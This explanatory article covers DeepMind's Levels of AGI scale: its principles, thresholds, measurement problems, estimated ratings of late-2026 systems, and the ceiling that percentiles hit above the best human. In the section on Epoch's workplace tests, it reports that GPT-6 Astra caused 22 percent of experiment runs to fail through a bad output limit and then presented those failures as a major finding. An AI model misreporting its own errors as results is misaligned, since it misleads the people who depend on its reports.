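# Levels of AGI measured against humans, and the single superhuman level at the top

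## What are the levels of AGI, and why do they compare machines with people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, so a chess program cannot write a letter. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means a general system that does better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both terms compare machines with people without specifying which people or which tasks.

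In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale to define these terms precisely. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) graded systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Their scale runs from Level 0, for tools with no AI, to Level 5, for systems that outperform every human. They use the term ASI for a general system at Level 5.

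### A word with too many meanings

Mark Gubrud coined "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about military technologies, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the DeepMind scale with seven others, independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. It caught on among researchers who thought their field had grown too narrow, with projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They used "AGI" to point back to the original goal of broadly capable machines, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, heard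 the term as an insult to everyone else's work.

By 2023 the term AGI was widely used, but its meaning was not settled. Morris and colleagues thought that a hundred AI experts would give a hundred related but different definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares definitions from three companies. Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks, Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that equalled people at most cognitive tasks but outperformed them at none would meet Google's definition but not the other two.

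The confusion has continued despite the attempt to end it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Without either, nobody can check or refute such claims.

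### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions and looked for what was worth keeping in each. They set aside Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a person tries to tell from text alone whether the other party is a machine, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They also set aside the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a program that literally has a mind, because there is no agreed way to check for one. They set aside Gubrud's comparison with the brain as well, because modern language models work well without learning in a human way.

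Other definitions came closer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed five concrete tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" approves of the concreteness but doubts that passing five tasks would be enough. OpenAI's definition offers a ready measure, economic value, but creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and a system has to be in use before it earns anything. In Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", an AI has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. "Levels of AGI" considers this even narrower but approves of its complex, many-step task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGIs because they could discuss almost anything in several languages. "Levels of AGI" replies that a system that writes code or does mathematics without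 being reliably correct has breadth but not enough performance.

"Levels of AGI" uses this review to derive six principles for a usable definition. One is to require only cognitive tasks, so a system doesn't need a robot body. These include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Another principle is to judge a system by what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it, because legal and ethical obstacles to using it don't affect its ability. A third is to test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even if those tasks are harder to score automatically.

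The other three principles do more to shape the top of the scale. The scale grades capabilities and ignores processes, so a rating does not depend on whether a system thinks like a human or is conscious. This avoids some very hard questions, but it also means that only results can distinguish two systems. If those results are measured only by comparison with people, two systems that both outperform everyone will get the same rating, however differently they work inside.

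Morris and colleagues also require both performance and generality. Stockfish, a chess engine, performs extremely well but has almost no generality, while a chatbot of 2023 was closer to the reverse. A single score would have to trade one against the other, and Morris and colleagues rate them on separate axes instead.

Their last principle is to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. They modeled this on the levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which run from 0, for no automation, to 5. In their view, those levels had made it possible to talk clearly about policy and progress on self-driving cars. In the abstract of the 2023 version, they hoped the AGI levels would work in the same way. The later abstract omits the comparison, but the argument for it remains in the body of the paper.

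Having several levels also lets rival definitions of AGI coexist. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may have different levels in mind. On the DeepMind scale, what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call AGI is at Level 1. The definitions of Legg, Suleyman and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan fit best at Level 2, and OpenAI's fits best at Level 4.

### The grid

The table sets out the scale with the examples that its authors chose in 2023. They describe the placing of systems as approximate.

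| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
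| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; language models for short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), Imagen and DALL-E 2 (pictures) | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
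| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | ASI: not yet achieved |

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that a score beats. Suppose 1,000 people each write an essay on the same subject. A program whose essay is better than 500 of theirs is at the 50th percentile, which makes it Competent at this task. It must beat 900 to be Expert and 990 to be Exceptional.

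The comparison depends heavily on who the 1,000 people are. From Level 2 upwards, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the skill in question. Its example is English writing, where the comparison group contains only adults who are literate and fluent in English. If the group were the whole world's population, a program that could write a few passable English sentences would beat most people, because most people write no English.

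The comparison group changes at both ends of the scale. Level 1 is defined against an unskilled human, with no percentile. Levels 2 to 4 are defined against "skilled adults", and Level 5 against "humans". The change at Level 5 probably matters little, since a system that beats the best skilled adult at a task has normally beaten children and unskilled adults too. The percentiles are also less exact than they look. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways of defining AGI, gives the scale high marks for making generality an explicit axis, but only partial credit on another criterion, because the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

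A narrow rating covers a single task or a small set of tasks. A general rating sets a minimum for most tasks, not an average across them. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. A system at the 99th percentile on half of all cognitive tasks and the 20th on the other half would average about the 60th percentile, but it would not count as a Competent AGI because it falls below the 50th percentile on half of the tasks.

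Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the chatbots of September 2023. They rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 systems overall, or "Emerging AGI". The rating is now out of date, but the reasoning behind it has held up better. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a level of AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes rising above it. They call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning that a system does expert work on some hard tasks and fails at others that most people find simple.

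The framework has changed little since it was introduced. The paper now titled *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) appeared online on 4 November 2023. The version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. In September 2025 Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they thought a better description. They did not change the thresholds or the 2023 examples.

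### Why people are the yardstick

Comparing machines with people is appealing partly because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Rating a system on a task takes only its score and the scores of some people. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciated having "a very practical, empirical definition". The comparison also keeps the scale close to what AGI had meant from the start, since nearly all the earlier definitions referred to people in some way.

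There are more substantial reasons to compare machines with people. Burnell and colleagues, a DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg, call human capabilities "a key reference point" because a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would be a historic and philosophical milestone and would have countless uses. Morris, Altman and colleagues add that many worries about safety and usability come from gaps between what people and models can do. If a program finds software flaws better than the people defending the software, that gap is important to know about. Similarly, whether a machine could replace an accountant depends on how it compares with accountants.

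OpenAI has its own five-tier scale of AI progress, which includes a tier for AI that does the work of an organisation. The DeepMind levels have no similar tier (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's scale describes the job a system can do, not the share of people it would outperform, so it is harder to apply to a single skill such as translation or chess.

Some critics outside computer science question measuring machines against people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities and some abilities interfere with each other. The DeepMind scale largely avoids this objection because it counts tasks and does not assume one underlying quantity. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan raises a more difficult point for the scale. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach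 for people a few hundred years ago, and Lupyan attributes this to accumulated knowledge and changed priorities, not greater intelligence. If Lupyan is right, the same machine could get a different percentile when compared with people of another generation or with different schooling.

Measuring AGI against human abilities also draws attention to the skills humans have. Morris, Altman and colleagues warn that frameworks built on human cognition may lead researchers to overlook skills that only machines have. This problem is minor at the lower levels but grows at Level 5.

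### The level at the top

Morris and colleagues define Superhuman performance as "outperforming 100% of humans". Their example of a narrow Superhuman system is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. A general Superhuman system, an ASI, could do a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match".

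The definition also covers abilities that people lack altogether. A system that could decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals would outperform all humans at these tasks, since no human can do them. An ASI might therefore perform a wider range of tasks than any system on the lower levels, and perform them better.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, sets a higher bar for ASI than the 2023 scale does. It reserves "ASI" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts, while the 2023 scale requires only that a system outperform individuals. It uses "AGI" to mean the median human level, which it equates with Competent AGI on the 2023 scale.

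On the 2023 scale, the top level, Superhuman (Level 5), covers any system that outperforms every individual, with no upper limit. Each level from Emerging to Exceptional ends where the next begins, and the bands narrow on the way up, with Competent covering 40 percentage points of the comparison group, Expert nine, and Exceptional roughly the last one. The driving levels that served as a model have a natural endpoint, because a car that can drive itself anywhere leaves no more driving to automate. But a system can keep improving at a task after it outperforms the best person. A general system that narrowly beat the best person at each task, and another that beat the first system as easily as Stockfish beats a beginner, would both be at Level 5.

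## How is a system's level measured, and what level have the systems of late 2026 reached?

To rate a system on the DeepMind scale, testers would have to choose a set of tasks and a group of people for comparison, test the system and the people under the same conditions, convert the scores to percentiles and combine those into one level. Nobody seems to have done all of this for any general system. Morris and colleagues proposed no test in 2023, because the work was so complex and because they wanted a wide range of organisations and disciplines to have a say in it. Their ratings of that year's chatbots were estimates.

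In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a three-stage protocol for most of these steps. Testers give the system a broad set of cognitive tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and chart where the system stands among them. The protocol resolves several questions that the 2023 scale left open, but it produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single level.

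### The tasks

A general rating needs tasks from the whole range of intellectual work. Morris and colleagues wanted a test to cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, dealing with other people, creativity and learning new skills. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. They did not settle which tasks to include, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. If learning were required, a system that did everything else well but learned poorly would stay at a low level.

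Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers measure each faculty with several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. They keep the tasks private so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party audits the tasks and results. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are not good enough for this, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

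The list could instead consist of practical skills, such as writing and coding, or of the ways people actually use AI. Morris, Altman and colleagues compare these options with a list of cognitive faculties. A list of ten or twenty faculties is short enough to grasp quickly, but nobody has yet shown that a high score for a faculty predicts good office work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there are too many to test them all. The US database O*NET has 232 work activities and the European catalogue ESCO has about 14,000 skills, so testers would have to pick a few and defend the choice. Actual use matters most to policymakers, but it changes as AI changes the economy, and it always lags behind what systems can do.

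Tests of practical skills usually get their tasks from people who do the work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes one benchmark for which freelancers supplied past projects, including the input files and the work they had delivered. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote new tasks for another benchmark, APEX-Agents, and put the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. These tasks are close to the real-life work the 2023 scale calls for, but each benchmark covers only a small part of the range needed for a general rating.

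### The people

The 2023 scale compares systems with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues instead use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also the knowledge people usually acquire through schooling and adult life.

The same performance can rank at very different percentiles in these two groups. Suppose 1,000 adults with a secondary education take a test in translating Japanese contracts, and 50 of them know Japanese well. A system beats the other 950 but only 15 of those 50. It has beaten 965 of the 1,000, which puts it between the 96th and 97th percentiles of the whole sample. Among the people with the skill, it is at the 30th percentile. On the 2023 thresholds, it would be Expert at this task by the first figure and below Competent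 by the second.

This effect is easy to put into a formula. Let *s* be the share of the sample that has the skill and *k* the share of those skilled people that the system beats. If it also beats everyone without the skill, its percentile in the whole sample, written as a fraction, is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*.

In the example, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.965. The rarer the skill, the less the result depends on how the system compares with people who have it.

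Nearly all adults can follow a conversation or ignore a distraction, so for these skills a representative sample of adults is also a sample of skilled adults. Many of the ten faculties on the list are like this, which makes the choice of comparison group reasonable. But the list also includes medical, legal and financial knowledge under memory, and most people in a representative sample have never studied medicine or law. A system could know more about medicine than 90 percent of them and still know less than an average doctor.

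Morris, Altman and colleagues see a use for comparing systems with both ordinary adults and experts. Data on ordinary adults may be easier to get, but experts are the better comparison where safety or money is at stake. Testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, requires comparing it with expert programmers.

Comparing a system with a new group of skilled adults for every task also creates a standard that hardly any person could meet. A Competent AGI must at least match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at programming. Most people have only a few such skills. Morris and colleagues point out that individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent, but almost nobody would be rated Competent overall on their scale.

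### The conditions

Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Their example is a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative if the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. The same applies to office work. A translator with a good translation program is harder to beat than one with a dictionary, and will get even harder to beat as the program improves. If people may use the latest AI tools, a system may have to improve just to keep its percentile.

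Burnell and colleagues require that people and systems get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Even then, the tools can change what a task measures. If everyone may search the internet, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. The researchers leave the rules on tools to be decided for each test. They also recommend rating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate.

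Testers also have to decide how skilfully to use the system. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the picture generator DALL-E 2 was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best pictures. Testers also need to run each task more than once, because the same system can give very different results each time.

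A test result can't be placed on the scale without scores from people tested under the same conditions. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Astra is clearly better and faster, but its score isn't a percentile and doesn't show whether an experienced office worker would have done better. The time per task wouldn't affect a rating either. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed, but separately from the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

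### From scores to a level

Once testers have a percentile for each task, they must combine the percentiles, and the 2023 scale is least definite about this step. Morris and colleagues hesitated to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expected it to be very high, but probably not 100.

Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system beats 60 percent of skilled adults on six of them, 95 percent on three and 20 percent on one. It has reached the 50th percentile on nine tasks and the 90th on three. If "most tasks" means nine in ten, the system is a Competent AGI. If it means all ten, the weak task keeps the system at Emerging.

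The rating also depends on how finely testers divide the tasks. Suppose the weak task is managing a long project, and a tester splits it into scheduling, budgeting and supervising and finds the system at the 20th percentile on each. The ten tasks become twelve, and the system still reaches the 50th percentile on nine of them, which is now 75 percent. The same system no longer passes a nine-in-ten rule.

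If 100 skilled adults took each task, sampling error would also give a result of 60 percent a margin of about ten points either way, so each of the six middling tasks would only just clear the threshold. With 1,000 people per task, the margin would shrink to about three points, but the testers would have to find 1,000 skilled adults for every task.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the final step. They work out what percentage of the human sample a system beats in each faculty and show the ten results side by side. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that result, because no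 practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

A profile keeps information that a single level omits, but testers still have to combine results, because each faculty covers several tasks and gets one score. If they average the task results, a strong result in one kind of reasoning can hide a weak one in another. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of the system's abilities might be more robust. They have not yet published a profile of a real system, and the three in their paper are hypothetical.

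### Jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues define a system's jaggedness as the extent to which its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people as a group. A system with the human pattern would count as smooth, even though people are also better at some things than at others.

They propose a way to measure this. For each task, take the system's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the human scores spread:

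*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A *z* of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. A suggested cap on *z*, such as 3 in either direction, keeps one extreme result from outweighing the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the system's *z* values across all tasks. It is zero if the system has the same *z* on every task.

The worked example uses two tests. On AIME 2025, a US school mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, they averaged 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

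| Model | AIME 2025 | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | Average *z* | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3 percent at mathematics and the bottom 16 percent at visual puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so its abilities were also more even.

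Morris, Altman and colleagues meant this only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a general system. The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. The human mathematics scores come from students who qualified for a selective contest, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0.

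Jaggedness and level are separate measurements. A system equally bad at everything would have a jaggedness index of zero and a very low level. Morris, Altman and colleagues think that spikes of ability could change society before the floor of general capability gets high. They think this is unlikely while the floor remains at Emerging, since even a brilliant mathematician needs some memory and planning to have much effect. They also say jaggedness might be temporary, if advanced systems learn to repair their own weaknesses.

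Performance is also uneven within tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to one that looks similar. Its score on the task averages over such questions, so two systems at the same percentile could differ greatly in how far a user can rely on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the variation between tasks and contexts as a reason why no single metric easily captures what AI systems can do.

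### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

No official or published rating of a late-2026 system on the DeepMind levels appears to exist. The most recent statement from the team behind the levels is the September 2025 revision of their paper, which still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved by any public system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* repeated the rating of Emerging in June 2026, but relied on older sources. The claims of AGI that accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra were not ratings on this scale either. Anyone who wants a rating has to infer it from tests that had other purposes.

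The most impressive results are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei. In November, Linford reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version.

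A model that solves an open problem has done what no mathematician had managed before. The model produced results on only about 9 percent of the problems it received, but mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try, and none of them tries 4,000. A rating below Exceptional for research mathematics would therefore be hard to defend. Whether the model outperforms 100 percent of humans depends partly on whether the task is one problem or mathematics as a whole. Either way, the rating is narrow, and research mathematics covers only a few of the tasks that count toward a general rating.

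Systems have also been tested on learning, which the 2023 scale treats as essential to generality. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of the levels. Two months before Astra's release, the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Such findings go out of date quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in the October issue that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

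Progress is also uneven between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These scores compare models with each other, not with people, so they can't be converted into levels.

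Results from ordinary professional work are much less impressive. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article, and graded the models on the same criteria as human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one case, Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable produced a crowded one, whereas a human designer had made a simple chart.

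Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, as in the earlier test. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

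These results do not show how a model ranks among skilled adults, because Epoch did not test a sample of them. A score of 65 percent on Epoch's criteria is not the 65th percentile, and failing to meet the standard does not mean a model is below the median. Many skilled adults might fail too, since a research group presumably hires people who are better than average at its work. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, when they analyzed a data center. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, models will keep failing most of those that remain.

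The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a percentile. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a total of $144,000. The projects are in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human graders compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

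With some assumptions, this result can be converted to the scale's percentiles. On any one project, a system's percentile is the chance that it beats a skilled person picked at random. If the professionals in the index are typical of their fields, Fable 5's average percentile across the projects was about 16. In that case, it reached the 50th percentile on at most about 32 percent of the projects, far short of "most tasks". It would have reached that limit only by being exactly at the 50th percentile on those projects and at zero on all the others (0.32 × 50 = 16).

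The estimate is rough. Freelancers who win paid work may be better than the median, which would make the system look worse than it is. The projects lean towards design and media, while language models are better with text and code. Fable 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, which matters in a year when the top score rose about sixfold. But these errors would have to be large to turn 32 percent into a very high percentage.

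Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, has a more favourable opinion. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This is similar to Competent AGI, but leaves out tasks that involve dealing with other people. Mollick concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. In his experience, its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors and made-up facts of earlier models. This is the judgment of one experienced user with early access, not a measurement, but it fits Epoch's finding that models do worst on open-ended tasks that need judgment.

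By the rules of 2023, the best public systems of late 2026 are probably still at Level 1, Emerging AGI, though close to Level 2, Competent. This is mainly because the rules require a system to reach a level on a very high share of tasks, measured against people who have the skill. Someone who required only a bare majority of computer-based tasks could reasonably call the same systems Competent, and comparing them with all adults who finished secondary school would strengthen that case. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is harder to place because it has no published results on ordinary work. It could belong near the top of the scale for mathematics and near the bottom for general ability.

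## Why does the scale stop telling systems apart once they beat every human?

On the DeepMind scale, a system's grade for a task depends only on the share of the comparison group it beats. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so once a system beats the best person in the group, further improvement does not change its grade.

### Where the percentile runs out

Suppose *N* people take a test. For any score *x*, let

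*F*(*x*) = (number of people who scored below *x*) / *N*.

A system that scores *x* has the percentile *F*(*x*), written as a fraction. Statisticians call this kind of function the group's distribution function, but they usually also count people who scored exactly *x*. This version leaves those people out because the system only tied with them.

As *x* goes up, *F* climbs from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 just above the best person's score and stays there. If the best person scored 400 points, a system with 401 points has *F* = 1, and so does a system with 40,000.

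Adding more levels based on percentiles would not help. A new level at the 99.9th percentile would separate some systems that are still below the best person, but no rule based on *F* can separate 401 points from 40,000, because *F* is 1 for both. *F* also counts only people, so the system with 40,000 points could beat the other in every contest without changing either percentile.

The same thing happens with speed, so the problem doesn't depend on what intelligence is. A car at 60 kilometers an hour and an airliner at 900 are both faster than every human, so both are at the 100th percentile of human runners. We can still tell their speeds apart because kilometers per hour don't depend on a comparison with runners. The argument shows only that a percentile would not reflect large differences above the best human. Whether such differences exist varies from task to task.

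Percentiles have this limit because they use only the order of the scores, which is also what makes them convenient. Doubling every score above 300 would change no percentile, so testers never have to decide whether the step from 390 to 400 points is as big as the step from 40 to 50. Among people, this loses little information, because two clearly different scores usually have other people's scores between them, and counting those people gives a rough idea of the distance. But no person's score falls between those of two systems that both beat the best person, so percentiles can't show how far apart the systems are.

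If the skill of a million adults follows a bell curve, Level 2 (Competent) begins at the average, Level 3 (Expert) at 1.28 standard deviations above it, and Level 4 (Exceptional) at 2.33. The most skilled person is near 4.75. A system at 6 and a system at 60 are both at Level 5, although the distance between them is more than eleven times the distance between the average person and the most skilled.

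In principle, the two systems have different percentiles, because a bell curve never quite reaches 1. *F* falls short of 1 by about one part in a billion at 6 standard deviations and by about one part in 10<sup>784</sup> at 60. But these figures come from the formula, not from measurements of people. Among the world's eight billion inhabitants, the formula predicts about eight above 6 standard deviations, so a system at that point would beat everyone in the group of a million but perhaps not everyone alive. The formula predicts fewer than one person beyond about 6.3.

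The number of standard deviations has no upper limit, but Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping it at 3 for their jaggedness index. With that cap, the systems at 6 and 60 would both count as 3, as would about 1,350 of the million people.

### Ten thousand people in one level

Level 4 already covers a wide range of human ability. The table shows how wide by putting the same million adults in order of skill. An explanation of its last column follows the table.

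| Equal in skill to | Percentile | Standard deviations above average | Level | −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000th best person | 50 | 0 | Competent begins | 0.3 |
| 100,000th best | 90 | 1.28 | Expert begins | 1 |
| 10,000th best | 99 | 2.33 | Exceptional begins | 2 |
| 1,000th best | 99.9 | 3.09 | Exceptional | 3 |
| 100th best | 99.99 | 3.72 | Exceptional | 4 |
| 10th best | 99.999 | 4.26 | Exceptional | 5 |
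| Best person | 99.9999 | 4.75 | Exceptional | 6 |
| Nobody: a system at 6 | 100 | 6 | Superhuman | No value |
| Nobody: a system at 60 | 100 | 60 | Superhuman | No value |

Level 4 (Exceptional) covers about 10,000 people. They span 2.43 standard deviations on the bell curve, slightly more than Competent and Expert combined. A system as good as the 9,000th-best translator and one as good as the second-best would both be Exceptional. Testers could still separate them by adding a level, because their percentiles differ (99.1 and 99.9998).

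A logarithm spreads out this crowded stretch. The quantity 1 − *F* is the share of people the system does not beat, and −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *F*) rises by one point each time that share shrinks to a tenth. The distance from the 10,000th-best person to the best is less than one percentage point on the percentile scale but four points on the logarithmic scale, from 2 to 6.

The new scale still ends at the best person. A system that beats everyone has 1 − *F* = 0, and zero has no logarithm. Even if the result were defined as infinite, it would be the same for 401 points and for 40,000. The steps also measure rarity among people, not amounts of skill. Going from 1 to 2 takes about one standard deviation, while going from 5 to 6 takes only half of one.

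Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale of this type for AI. They grade test questions by difficulty, using the share *p* of the world's population that would answer correctly:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*).

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. The scale runs from 0 to 5 for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and a system's results at each level determine its position. This improves on a percentile within one test because results from easy and hard tests can go on the same scale.

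Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate *p* from the results of smaller groups. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. An error of 3 points matters little for a question that half the world can answer. For a question at level 3, which one person in a thousand can answer, the same error would be thirty times the true figure. Errors are probably smaller for such rare successes, but the logarithm stretches the part of the scale where *p* is small and data are scarcest.

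With a base of 10 and eight billion people, a question that only one living person could answer would be at level 9.9. The researchers found that the best-fitting base varies between abilities, from about 1 to 32, so the limit would vary too. In every case, a question that nobody can answer has *p* = 0 and therefore no level.

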